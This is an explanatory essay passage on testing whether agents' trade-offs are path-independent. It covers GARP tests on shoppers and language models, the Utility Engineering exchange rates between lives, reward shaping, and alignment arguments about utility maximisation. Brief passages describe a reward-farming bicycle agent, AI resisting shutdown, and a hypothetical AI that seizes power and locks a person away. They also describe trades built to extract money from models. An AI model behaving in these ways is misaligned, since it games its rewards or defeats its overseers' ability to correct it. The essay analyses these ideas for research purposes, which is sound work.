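| Week | Coins per pound of tea and of sugar | Bundle | Spent | Cost of next bundle in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 0.5 | 5 lb tea | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 2 | 4 lb of each | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | 20 lb tea | 20 | 5 |

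The first two purchases imply that 5 pounds of tea are at least as good as 20. But in week 3 the buyer paid 20 coins for 20 pounds when 5 pounds would have cost 5. The money pump index for this loop is 15/40, or 37.5 per cent. Afriat's index is still 1, the score for fully consistent choices. This is because the first two comparisons are exact ties in cost, so tolerating even the slightest waste removes them and breaks the loop.

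Andrews shows that exact ties almost never occur if a tester draws the prices at random from a continuous range. In that case, an efficiency index of 1 means that GARP holds. The money pump index detects every failure of GARP, but it can jump when a buyer's choices barely change.

The money pump index is also hard to compute. With 26 purchases there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible loops, and Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in a comment on the index, show that finding its mean or median over all of a buyer's violations is impractical for large datasets. Lanier and colleagues instead calculate the most an arbitrageur could extract in total without losing money in any round, which requires only a simple linear programme.

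### What 494 households bought

Echenique and colleagues applied their index to supermarket checkout records from a large city in the American Midwest. The records cover the food purchases of 494 households between June 1991 and June 1993. To reduce the effect of stockpiling, the economists added up each household's purchases over four-week periods, which gave 26 observations per household.

They checked every loop of two, three or four observations and found that 396 households violated GARP, all but one of them in a loop of two. Most violations were small. The median money pump index was about 6 per cent, or roughly $12.80 of the average monthly food bill of $213. Violations were also rare, as the typical violating household had only 2 inconsistent pairs out of 325.

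Some of these violations may come from errors in the prices, because the economists used shelf prices and some customers paid less with coupons. If the errors are as large as the typical coupon discount, none of the violations is large enough to show that a household is irrational. The errors would have to be as small as about a fifth of that size before even 5 per cent of the violations became statistically significant. However, the test assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a household in every period, and by design it rejects rationality too rarely.

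Changes in taste could also produce violations. For example, people might want more ice cream in summer, which would make comparisons between summer and winter look inconsistent. Echenique and colleagues found no such pattern. The average index was 1.52 per cent between summer and winter, and 2.16 per cent between winter and spring. This result doesn't rule out seasonal tastes, because shops may lower the price of ice cream when demand is high.

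A pass is hard to interpret because randomly generated purchases can also pass. When the economists replaced each household's purchases with random ones, only three or four households violated GARP, compared with 396 in the real data. One likely reason is that random spending on many brands averages out, so the simulated households behave much like buyers who spend a fixed share of their budget on each good. A utility function fits such buyers exactly.

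### Giving language models a budget

GARP is easier to test on language models than on people because researchers can give a model hundreds of budgets at little cost. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in tasks about risk, time, sharing with others, and food. According to Andrews, its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four, higher than that of people in comparable experiments. But each task involved relatively few budgets and only two goods, so it could not reveal inconsistencies that require three goods. The scores also changed with the wording of the task.

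*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared versions of GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama with people and with simulated choices. All four models were more consistent than the simulated choices. Llama was less consistent than people in decisions about risk, and Qwen was more consistent than people in decisions about sharing.

Role-playing can make a model less consistent. Andrews reports that Wen (2025) gave models roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" and found that the models then satisfied GARP much less often. A tester should therefore keep the role fixed while collecting a set of choices, as Andrews recommends, just as they should measure all of a person's rates while the person is in the same mood.

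According to Andrews's summary, Tak and colleagues (2026) found that language models widely violated the axioms of expected utility, which concern choices between gambles, but that models that wrote out more reasoning before answering had fewer violations. Chadwick and colleagues (2025) used such inconsistencies to construct series of trades and bets that extract money from language models.

Andrews found no test of whether one set of beliefs and one utility function can explain all of a model's choices under uncertainty. A model could pass separate tests of its beliefs and its preferences and still fail such a test.

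*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that several models choose between investment portfolios much as textbook investors would. However, they often put different weights on two identical portfolios if the labels or positions change, which in a person would mean wanting to swap a portfolio for an exact copy.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results of this kind depend on the prompt, the subject, the model and even its version. Andrews proposes describing one choice problem in several ways and testing all the answers together, so that such differences count as failures. He also suggests training models to reduce their inconsistencies, which would correct them in a way that an exploited trading program is not corrected. A perfect score would still mean only that some utility function fits the choices in the test, and that function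 could be a terrible one.

### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known exchange rates for language models come from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They showed each model two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and asked which it preferred. They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and usually repeated it ten times. Their main experiment used 500 outcomes and 23 models.

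They then fitted a utility to each outcome, treating the utility as a random quantity with its own average and spread. The further apart two averages are, relative to the spreads, the more reliably the model should choose the outcome with the higher average.

"Utility Engineering" (Mazeika et al., 2025) estimated exchange rates by asking language models about different numbers of the same thing, such as lives saved in a particular country. For each good, it fitted a curve of the form a × ln N + b, where N is the number of units, and dropped goods that the curve fitted badly. The results imply that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly 10 Christian lives for one atheist's. When asked directly, the same model may deny that it prefers one country's people to another's.

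These rates can't show whether the model's trade-offs are path-independent, because they come from fitted utilities. Suppose the curves for lives in three countries are:

- Country A: ln N
- Country B: ½ ln N − ln 2
- Country C: ln N − ln 2

One life in A then has the same utility as 4 in B or 2 in C, so exchanging A for B, B for C and C for A leads back to one life in A. The loop closes because each exchange preserves utility, and it would close for any three increasing curves, however inconsistent the answers behind them were. The published rates also compare every good with a single reference good, such as lives in the United States. These comparisons form a spanning tree, which has no loops to check.

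The evidence for consistency has to come from how well the utilities fit the answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities predicted new answers better for more capable models. They also checked randomly chosen sets of three outcomes for cycles, and in the largest models the probability of a cycle was below 1 per cent.

Exchange rates can be inconsistent even when such cycles are rare. Suppose a model would trade one life in A for two in B, one in B for two in C, and two in C for one in A. If a tester asks only about single lives, the model prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, so there is no cycle. But starting with one life in A, the trades lead to two in B, then four in C, then two in A. To find the inconsistency, a tester would have to compare unequal numbers of lives.

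The questions also offered no way to decline. When a choice was difficult, some models picked whichever outcome came first, or whichever came second. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, and treating it as a 50–50 preference did improve the fit. But an agent like the one with the pizzas, which keeps whatever topping it has, isn't indifferent, and we can't distinguish it from an indifferent agent using forced choices. The exchange-rate questions don't combine goods in one bundle, so they can't show whether the rate between two goods depends on how much of a third the model has.

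Finally, the answers are stated preferences rather than actual trades. When Mazeika and colleagues asked language models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models picked the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time.

*LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by Arctotherium, later estimated more exchange rates by a similar method. Repeating the method on other models can show whether the biases persist, but it can't test path independence if the rates again come from fitted utilities.

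### Small improvements

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Otherwise its preferences form a loop, because it prefers the improved A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used this idea to test the claim that large models have coherent preferences.

They took 100 of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used and had a language model write three better and three worse versions of each, so that each set had seven versions including the original. They kept only the sets that another model could reliably put in order. Each tested model then compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes, answering 20 times per comparison. A set passed against a given outcome if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

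When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time on average. When they compared the versions with other outcomes, only 59.5 per cent of the sets passed.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
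| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped five of these six models, but larger size didn't reliably help. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini both with and without reasoning. This contradicts the simple claim that coherence grows with scale. However, Ajayi and colleagues note that the effect of size is hard to isolate because developers often train small models on the output of larger ones.

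The pass rate overstates the inconsistency in some ways. One changed answer out of 20 can make a set fail, and the choices mostly moved in the right direction. A curve that never falls captured 93 per cent of the variation on average. So a low pass rate doesn't mean an outsider could extract much from the model.

The pass rate can also overstate a model's consistency, because a model that gives the same answer to all seven versions passes. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but its answers responded to the improvements least often, with a clear trend in only 58 per cent of its comparisons, against an average of 77 per cent. This isn't necessarily a fault, because small improvements shouldn't change the answer when an outcome is far better or worse than the alternative. But it makes many of the passes weak evidence of consistency.

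Failures were most common for outcomes about religion and personal freedom and least common for those about human life and other species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training data. If so, more precise measurement would not remove the failures, because the data contain several sets of values.

### Testing a model's exchange rates around a loop

A direct test of path independence requires measuring a separate rate for each pair of goods. Mazeika and colleagues instead derived their rates from one fitted utility per outcome, and Ajayi and colleagues compared outcomes without measuring rates.

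To study patience, Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums later. They then estimated the later sum at which a model would choose each option half the time. A tester could estimate the exchange rate between any two goods in the same way, using only answers about that pair.

The tester also has to carry the amounts from one step to the next. In the example with three curves, a single life in A is worth 4 in B, a single life in B is worth one in C, and a single life in C is worth half a life in A. These rates multiply to 4 × 1 × ½ = 2, although a utility function exists. The rates change with the number of lives, so multiplying the rates for single lives gives a false failure. A valid test of a loop has these steps:

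1. Start with a fixed amount of the first good, such as 100 units. Find the amount of the second good that the model likes equally.
2. Find the amount of the third good that it likes as much as that amount of the second.
3. Find the amount of the first good that it likes as much as that amount of the third.
4. Divide the result by the starting amount. If the model's answers come from one utility function, the ratio is 1, apart from random error.

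As with a person's trades, the tester should repeat the loop to rule out chance. If each of the three steps has an independent error of about 5 per cent, a ratio of 1.2 is only about two standard errors from 1. If the rates depend on the amounts, the tester should also start from several different amounts.

Testing a triangle takes 600 questions if the tester tries ten candidate amounts for each of the three steps and collects 20 answers for each amount. That is few compared with the roughly 420,000 questions Ajayi and colleagues asked each model. The tester should ask each question in a new conversation, so that the model can't adjust its answers to match earlier ones, and keep the role the same throughout.

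Varying the wording would show where an inconsistency comes from. If loops close when every step uses the same wording but fail when the wording changes between steps, the model may have a separate utility function for each wording. Someone who controls the wording could still exploit the model, just as they could profit from a person's changes of mood. If loops fail even when the wording stays the same, no single utility function fits the model's answers to that wording.

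## Judging alignment arguments from consistent trade-off rates

Several arguments about how advanced AI will behave infer a utility function from consistent trade-offs. Some use loops of trades, while others assume that an agent already maximizes something and derive its trade-offs from that. The best-known example, the hospital argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, resembles a loop argument but assumes a goal from the start.

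### One price per life

In the essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, with a budget of $100 million and a long list of options. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves 3 lives, a liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one, and training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and saves about 100. Robert wants to save as many lives as possible and doesn't care about money. Yudkowsky argues that if Robert succeeds, his choices must fit a single price per life. He funds the options that cost less than this per life and rejects those that cost more.

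To see why, suppose Robert pays for the transplant and turns down ten dialysis machines. The same million dollars would have saved 30 lives instead of one, so he wasn't saving as many as possible. If he can fund any fraction of an option, he can make a swap like this whenever he funds one option and rejects another that costs less per life. Once no such swap is left, every option he funds costs no more per life than any option he rejects. His choices then fit any price per life between the most he paid and the least he refused to pay, which is why they could fit every price from $500,000 to $600,000.

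Suppose option i costs cᵢ dollars and saves lᵢ lives, and Robert chooses what fraction of each option to fund from a limited budget. At the best choice, one more dollar would save λ lives. Economists call λ a shadow price because it measures what a little more of a limited resource would achieve. Robert fully funds any option with lᵢ > λcᵢ and rejects any with lᵢ < λcᵢ. The price per life is 1/λ dollars.

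| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | 100 | $10,000 |
| B | $3 million | 30 | $100,000 |
| C | $10 million | 20 | $500,000 |
| D | $10 million | 10 | $1 million |

If Robert has $3 million to spend on these options, he funds A and two-thirds of B, and saving one more life would take another $100,000. If he has $9 million, he funds A, B and half of C, and saving one more life would take another $500,000. The price of saving one more life is five times higher, although Robert still cares about the same thing.

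The hospital argument derives an exchange rate from a goal, unlike a loop argument, which derives values from exchange rates. It doesn't require any trade to be reversible, and Robert never returns to where he began. The price also doesn't show that he is indifferent between a life and $500,000. He would accept $600,000 to give up the chance to save one person, but only because the money would save more than one person elsewhere. He would refuse if he had nothing left to spend it on.

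Yudkowsky points out that large options complicate the argument. Robert can't buy an option that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million, or $2,000 per life, because it exceeds his budget. Yudkowsky thinks Robert would still buy the affordable options with the lowest cost per life, but that doesn't always save the most lives. Suppose Robert has $6 million and three all-or-nothing options. One saves 10 lives for $4 million, and each of the other two saves 7 lives for $3 million. He saves the most lives, 14, by buying the two smaller options. But he then rejects an affordable option at $400,000 per life and pays about $429,000 per life for the others, so no single price per life fits his choices.

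This matters little if the options are small compared with the budget. Robert can fund them in order of cost per life, lowest first, until he can't afford the next one. He then falls short of the best possible result by fewer lives than that next option would have saved.

Yudkowsky extends the argument to an administrator who gives different weights to children and old people. He claims that either some consistent pair of weights fits the administrator's choices, or rearranging the money would save more people in one group without losing any in the other. This claim also requires divisible options. Suppose the whole budget can save 10 children, 10 old people, or 4 of each. Choosing 4 of each isn't wasteful, because each alternative saves nobody from one of the groups. But no weights make it the best choice. Saving 10 children is better if a child counts for at least as much as an old person,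 and saving 10 old people is better otherwise. If the administrator could fund half of each of the larger options, that would save 5 of each, so choosing 4 of each would be wasteful.

### What American life-saving programmes cost

Real spending on saving lives is far from fitting a single price. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams and colleagues, 1995) collected estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States. It measured the cost per year of life saved, which gives more weight to saving a child than to saving an old person. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

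Tammy Tengs and John Graham then used national figures for 185 of the programmes to work out how much a better allocation would achieve. In a report for the NCPA, an American think tank, a member of the research team says these programmes cost about $21.4 billion a year and save about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective programmes would save 1,230,000 years, or 638,000 more.

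The cost of saving a year of life differed enormously between some programs. Controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved, and every plant did it. Screening black newborns for sickle cell anaemia cost $236 per year of life saved, but a fifth of them weren't screened. Moving $45,000 a year from the emission controls to the screening would save 192 years of life, while the plants' workers would lose almost none.

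The report also works through ten programmes that together cost $210 million a year and save 7,645 years of life. If the same money went first to the programmes with the lowest cost per year of life saved, it would save 9,325 years. The money would run out after paying for heart transplants for 61 per cent of the patients who need one, so the shadow price would be the cost of saving a year of life through transplants, about $158,000.

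These figures support the mathematics of the hospital argument. No single price fits the spending, and moving the money would save more years of life. But they don't show that anyone's preferences are inconsistent, because hospitals, regulators, companies and patients each pay for part of the spending and no one person controls all of it. Like the three fruit dealers, people can each be consistent and still waste resources as a group.

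The payers may also want benefits other than added years of life. The NCPA report acknowledges that seat belts prevent injuries as well as deaths and that environmental rules protect ecosystems. The legal scholar Heinzerling, in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions*, objects that Tengs and Graham ignore such benefits and that their method relies on controversial moral judgements about whose life is worth saving. She also rejects the use of their data to accuse federal regulation of "statistical murder". Government regulations account for only $4.11 billion of the spending. Reallocating that money among regulations would save another 117,000 years of life, less than a fifth of the total gain.

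An observer must therefore decide what the spending is for before calling it wasteful. Yudkowsky can skip this step because he tells us Robert wants only to save lives.

### When a field of preferences has a utility function

A critic worried that theorems about utility functions prove too much, because people can describe anything as having a utility function. Wentworth replied that the vast majority of possible fields are not conservative (a conservative field adds up to zero around every closed loop), and that the same restriction applies to preferences. He claimed that if an agent's preferences form a field of arrows in a finite-dimensional space, a utility function can summarise them if and only if the field is conservative.

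This is exactly right if each arrow's length matters, as it does when the arrows show prices in coins that are always worth the same to the agent.

But the weaker condition is enough if we only want to know which trades the agent accepts, because an integrating factor can correct the arrows' lengths. For example, the force that did 5 joules of work around a square had components 5y and 10x. Suppose these instead measure how strongly an agent wants more tea and more sugar when it holds x pounds of tea and y pounds of sugar. The field isn't conservative, but if the agent has some sugar, we can multiply each arrow by y to get 5y² and 10xy. These are the slopes of 5xy², so the agent has a utility function. Multiplying an arrow by a positive number doesn't change its direction, so the small trades that increase 5xy² are exactly the ones the agent accepted under the original arrows.

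Wentworth treats "acyclic" as a synonym for "conservative", but the example shows that they differ. The total around the square isn't zero, yet no series of trades that the agent considers improvements can return it to its starting point, because each such trade raises 5xy². A utility function requires that there be no cycles of improving trades, which is Ville's condition.

His reply to the critic still holds after the correction, because most fields over three or more goods fail even the weaker condition. But any smooth field of non-zero arrows over two goods satisfies it near each bundle, so finding a utility function in that case is unsurprising.

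Wentworth has also warned against reading too much into a utility function of this kind. An electric field has a potential, but the charges moving through it don't plan anything. Conversely, a system with plenty of resources might waste many of them and still reach its goals. A potential is therefore weak evidence that a system pursues goals in the sense that worries people about AI.

### Can a bacterium's reactions fail the test?

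When asked for a surprising prediction from utility theory, Wentworth gave one about bacteria. A bacterium can often turn substance A into B by one reaction and B back into A by another. If running both wastes energy, he expects the cell to suppress one of them. More generally, he predicts that at any given time we can assign a value to every substance in the cell's metabolism, such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose inputs are worth more than its products. He made this prediction without having seen evidence either way.

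As it stands, the prediction can't fail. A chemical reaction has a net forward flow only if it lowers free energy, so the chemical potentials of its inputs must add up to more than those of its products. If we value each substance at the negative of its chemical potential, the products of every such reaction are worth more than the inputs. This holds at constant temperature and pressure, provided that we count a substance on two sides of a membrane as two goods. If some values are negative, we can make them all positive by adding the same large amount for every atom. This doesn't change any comparison, because reactions neither create nor destroy atoms.

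Even an obviously wasteful process can be consistent with these values. When cells break down sugar, they turn fructose 6-phosphate into fructose 1,6-bisphosphate. This uses a molecule of ATP, which carries energy around the cell, and leaves a molecule of ADP. When cells make sugar, they turn the second compound back into the first and release phosphate, but don't get the ATP back. If both reactions run at once, which biochemists call a futile cycle, the cell ends up with the same sugar and less ATP.

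Under standard conditions, the first reaction releases 14.2 kilojoules per mole and the second releases 16.3. With reversed chemical potentials as the values, each reaction therefore appears to be a gain. The gains total 30.5 kilojoules, the energy released by breaking down a mole of ATP. These values rate ATP as worth less than its breakdown products, as if losing ATP were good for the cell.

The prediction rules something out if we require ATP to be worth more than the ADP and phosphate it leaves behind. The first reaction is then worthwhile only if fructose 1,6-bisphosphate is worth more than fructose 6-phosphate by at least the value lost when ATP becomes ADP. The second is worthwhile only if that difference is no greater than the value of the phosphate it releases. The water it uses is too plentiful to matter. No values satisfy both conditions, so the futile cycle is a money pump.

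Cells largely avoid this cycle. In many cells, AMP builds up when ATP runs low, and it speeds up the first reaction or slows down the second. A cell may run the first reaction after a meal and the second during a fast. This doesn't contradict the prediction, because the values can change with the cell's circumstances.

Other futile cycles do occur. In labelled-carbon experiments, the bacterium *E. coli* converted the compound phosphoenolpyruvate into oxaloacetate and back when glucose was scarce, using up ATP. In 1995, the microbiologists James Russell and Gregory Cook reviewed cases in which bacteria with plenty of sugar but too little of another nutrient, such as nitrogen, burn ATP without growing. A cell that can't use its extra ATP for growth may lose nothing by burning it, in which case ATP isn't worth more to the cell at that moment than what it breaks down into.

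A futile cycle may also have a purpose. Brown fat in mammals pumps protons across a membrane and lets them leak back, which keeps the animal warm. A cycle can also make a cell more responsive. If a reaction runs forward at 100 units and backward at 90, the net flow is 10, and speeding up the forward reaction by 10% doubles it to 20.

Wentworth allows for such cases. He expects exceptions where a cell spends energy to hold a concentration steady or react quickly, and says that an unexplained failure of the prediction should lead biologists to a function they hadn't noticed. If they looked and found none, he would count that heavily against the theory. Another participant in the discussion complained that this leaves it unclear what could prove the theory wrong. The complaint has some merit, because heat, speed and control all count as extra goods, and with enough of them any cycle looks worthwhile.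 But the prediction is testable if biologists decide what the cell needs before they measure its reactions.

### Extra rewards that cannot change the best policy

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from numerical rewards, and designers often add extra rewards to speed this up. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. In early experiments they rewarded it for moving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point.

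Suppose, as a simplification, that the program gets one point for every metre it moves closer to the goal. If it travels in a circle with a radius of 20 metres, it gets 40 metres closer during half of each lap and 40 metres farther away during the other half. It gains 40 points per lap and can keep collecting them forever. If it also lost a point for every metre it moved away, each lap would net zero.

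Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this into a theorem in 1999. Choose any potential Φ, which gives a number to each state, such as minus the distance from the goal. When the program moves from state s to state s′, add the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the program multiplies rewards for each step it has to wait. However the original rewards work, adding F never changes which policy is best. (A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.)

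The proof adds up the extra rewards along a path that starts in state s₀:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket. If the path goes on forever and Φ stays within fixed limits, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the program started, so the program's actions can't affect it. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change. If the task ends, Φ has to be zero in the final state for this to hold.

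Discounting changes the loop condition slightly. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the program moves from a state with a potential of 0 to one with a potential of 10 and back. The program earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 on the first move and 0 − 10 = −10 on the second. The second reward comes a step later, so it counts for 0.9 × −10 = −9, and the discounted total is zero.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that if extra rewards based on states and actions don't come from a potential, then in some environment they change the best policy for the worse. A designer who doesn't know how the environment works can therefore rely only on rewards that come from a potential.

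The goal in this result comes from the designer, not from path independence. The theorem uses path independence to identify extra rewards that don't interfere with that goal. If two programs have rewards that differ only by F, the same policies are best for both, so an observer can't tell from perfect behaviour which rewards a program has. A half-trained program may still behave differently with the extra rewards, because they are meant to speed up learning.

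### Must an advanced agent fill the gaps in its preferences?

An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The pizza agent that keeps whichever topping it has has incomplete preferences. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that advanced AI need not have complete preferences either. He concluded that money pumps give little reason to expect such systems to maximise expected utility.

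Thornley uses small improvements to distinguish a preferential gap from indifference. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever one gains an extra dollar. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when a dollar is added to the egg. A tester who forces a choice, as in the experiments on language models, can't tell indifference from a gap using a single pair of options.

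Such a person could lose by trading. They might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. They would be a dollar poorer, although neither swap went against their preferences. But they could have refused either swap, and Thornley proposes avoiding the loss with the rule that an agent should never choose something worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent following this rule would keep the album after giving up the egg and the dollar. Thornley shows that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the later ones.

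An agent that follows this rule is path-dependent. While it holds the album, it refuses to trade for the egg alone if it once had the egg and the dollar, but otherwise it may accept. An observer who recorded only its holdings would see it respond differently to the same offer, yet no outsider could money-pump it.

Yudkowsky replied that if an agent has no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction completed the money pump, and the agent shouldn't object. This works against an agent that accepts every such swap, but Thornley's agent refuses some of them. Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete case of an agent that is incoherent but doesn't lose out, and complained that a rock escapes money pumps too, because it has no preferences. Thornley answered that a rock can count as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete. His own example was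 an arbitrarily powerful agent that prefers A to a slightly worse version of A but has a preferential gap between each of them and B.

The two disagree less about what people are likely to build. Thornley accepts that people who build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it well, may end up with something close to an expected utility maximiser. He denies that a powerful agent that starts out with incomplete preferences would have to become one later. This matters because he has proposed using incomplete preferences to solve the shutdown problem, which is how to build a capable AI that doesn't interfere with people switching it off.

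Wentworth and David Lorell challenge this in *Why Not Subagents?*, which argues that an incomplete agent would gain by committing to fill the gaps in its preferences. In their example, the two people who share a pizza rate the toppings. John rates mushroom at 2, pepperoni at 3 and anchovy at 1, while David rates them at 1, 2 and 3. Suppose that half the time they hold mushroom and someone offers anchovy, which John vetoes. The other half, they hold anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, which David vetoes.

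| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their vetoes | 50% | 50% | – | 1.5 | 2 |
| Both give up their vetoes | – | 50% | 50% | 2 | 2.5 |

Both do better if they give up these vetoes in advance. If pepperoni is offered three times as often as anchovy, David should give up his veto only a third of the time, so that they have anchovy as often as before.

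*Why Not Subagents?* generalises this to any three options A, B and C where the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. If no such trio exists, a utility function fits the agent's preferences. Wentworth and Lorell infer that incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent with them will want to change them.

This doesn't contradict Thornley's result. His rule protects an agent from ending up with something worse than it could have had. Wentworth and Lorell's agent loses nothing it had, but misses a gain it could have expected on average. To get that gain, it has to forecast the offers correctly. If John and David give up both vetoes and pepperoni offers turn out to be nine times as common as anchovy offers, David's average falls from 2.8 to 2.1.

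The argument also doesn't establish which utility function the agent would end up with. When preferences have many gaps, there may be many ways to fill them, each better for some members of the committee than for others. Wentworth and Lorell describe choosing among these as a bargaining problem. So even if they are right that a capable agent would complete its preferences, we couldn't predict its final goals from the ones it started with.

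### Other obstacles to expected utility

Bales also rejects the inference from money pumps to expected utility, but he suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to predict how an AI will behave. His first objection is that expected utility also requires continuity, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must be willing to give up B for a gamble between A and C when the risk of C is small enough. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid even a tiny chance of C. That may be strange, but the penny removes the risk of C, so the agent doesn't suffer a certain loss.

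Bales doubts that advanced AI will avoid every certain loss either. A company board that decides by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even if each director's preferences are consistent. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards vote this way, presumably because hardly anyone exploits the cycle or because voting has other benefits. Fraudsters and better-informed investors also take advantage of people without using money pumps, so developers might protect an AI better by teaching it about finance than by removing the last inconsistency from its preferences, which also takes computing power.

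He concludes that competition will push AI systems towards behaviour that resembles maximising expected utility, but may not bring them close to it. This weaker conclusion fits the evidence from markets, where currency traders remove most of the inconsistencies that somebody can profit from and leave the rest.

### What the utility function is about

Bales's last objection is that even if an AI maximises expected utility, we can infer nothing about its behaviour from this alone, because a utility function that depends on the time or on the agent's own actions can fit anything it does. We can rule out some behaviour only if we restrict what the utility function can depend on, just as a tester has to limit how much history counts as part of a state.

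*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* works out one such restriction. Suppose an agent can move between any of three places at each step, and its utility depends only on where it ends up. An agent that always stays put chooses the kitchen over the garden if it starts in the kitchen, but does the reverse if it starts in the garden. This policy can be best only if all three places are equally good. But if the utility function can also reward individual steps, staying put can be best for an agent that likes standing still. With no limit on such rewards, every policy is best for some utility function.

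The theorem needs no adversary and no trades, so it avoids the objection that nobody will bother to money-pump an AI. It applies when an agent acts now to influence something much later, as any system that makes long-term plans must. But a commenter objected that the theorem assumes a utility function over outcomes, when the hard part is showing that an agent has one. Thornley could add that an agent that stays put may have a preferential gap between the rooms instead of being indifferent. The theorem also doesn't cover uncertainty.

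Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, thinks a powerful AI could have preferences about more than the distant future. In his example, an AI that wants a particular person to end up with power might lock that person away somewhere safe, seize power itself and hand it over later. An AI that wants the person to keep power throughout would presumably let them correct it. A utility function could describe either AI. The first AI's function depends only on the final state, so every path to that state is equally good, whereas the second AI's function depends on the whole path.

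Some people expect preferences about outcomes to crowd out all others as an AI reflects on what it wants. Byrnes replies that this treats the other preferences as rules the AI obeys reluctantly while looking for loopholes, whereas someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend will use all their intelligence to be one. A commenter counters that an AI with an aversion to committing murder itself might not build that aversion into its successor, whereas an AI that wanted more people to live would pass on that preference. Byrnes's example of an AI that wants a person to keep power throughout avoids this difficulty, because such an AI has a reason to build successors that want the same.

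He takes the effects of training more seriously. If developers reward a system only for results, the training may favour systems that care only about results. He thinks a different kind of reward function could avoid this, but that researchers still have to work out how to design one. Testing an AI's exchange rates can't settle whether he is right, because that depends on how developers train AI.

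### Premises to check

An argument that moves from consistent trade-off rates to a utility function, and from there to an AI's behaviour, relies on several premises that its author may not state:

1. The agent can reverse each trade and repeat it at the same rate. If it buys and sells at different rates, its trades determine only a range of values. If its options are large and indivisible, there may be no consistent values even though the agent wastes nothing.
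2. The agent wants more of every good on the list, and the list includes everything it wants. A bacterium with more ATP than it can use violates the first half of this premise, and an animal that burns energy to keep warm violates the second if the list leaves out heat.
3. The unit of measurement keeps its worth. Dollars per life can change with the budget, and coins can matter less to an agent as it gets richer. In such cases the rates can still come from a utility function, but the argument needs the weaker condition with an integrating factor.
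4. The description of the agent's state includes any history that affects its choices. Whoever makes the argument should fix this description before looking at the choices, because adding history afterwards can excuse any loss.
5. The conclusion is about rates, not goals. Consistent rates don't show whether a system plans ahead, whether it cares about the path or only the result, or whether it would resist being switched off. Those conclusions need separate evidence, such as how developers trained the system and what it does when its circumstances change.
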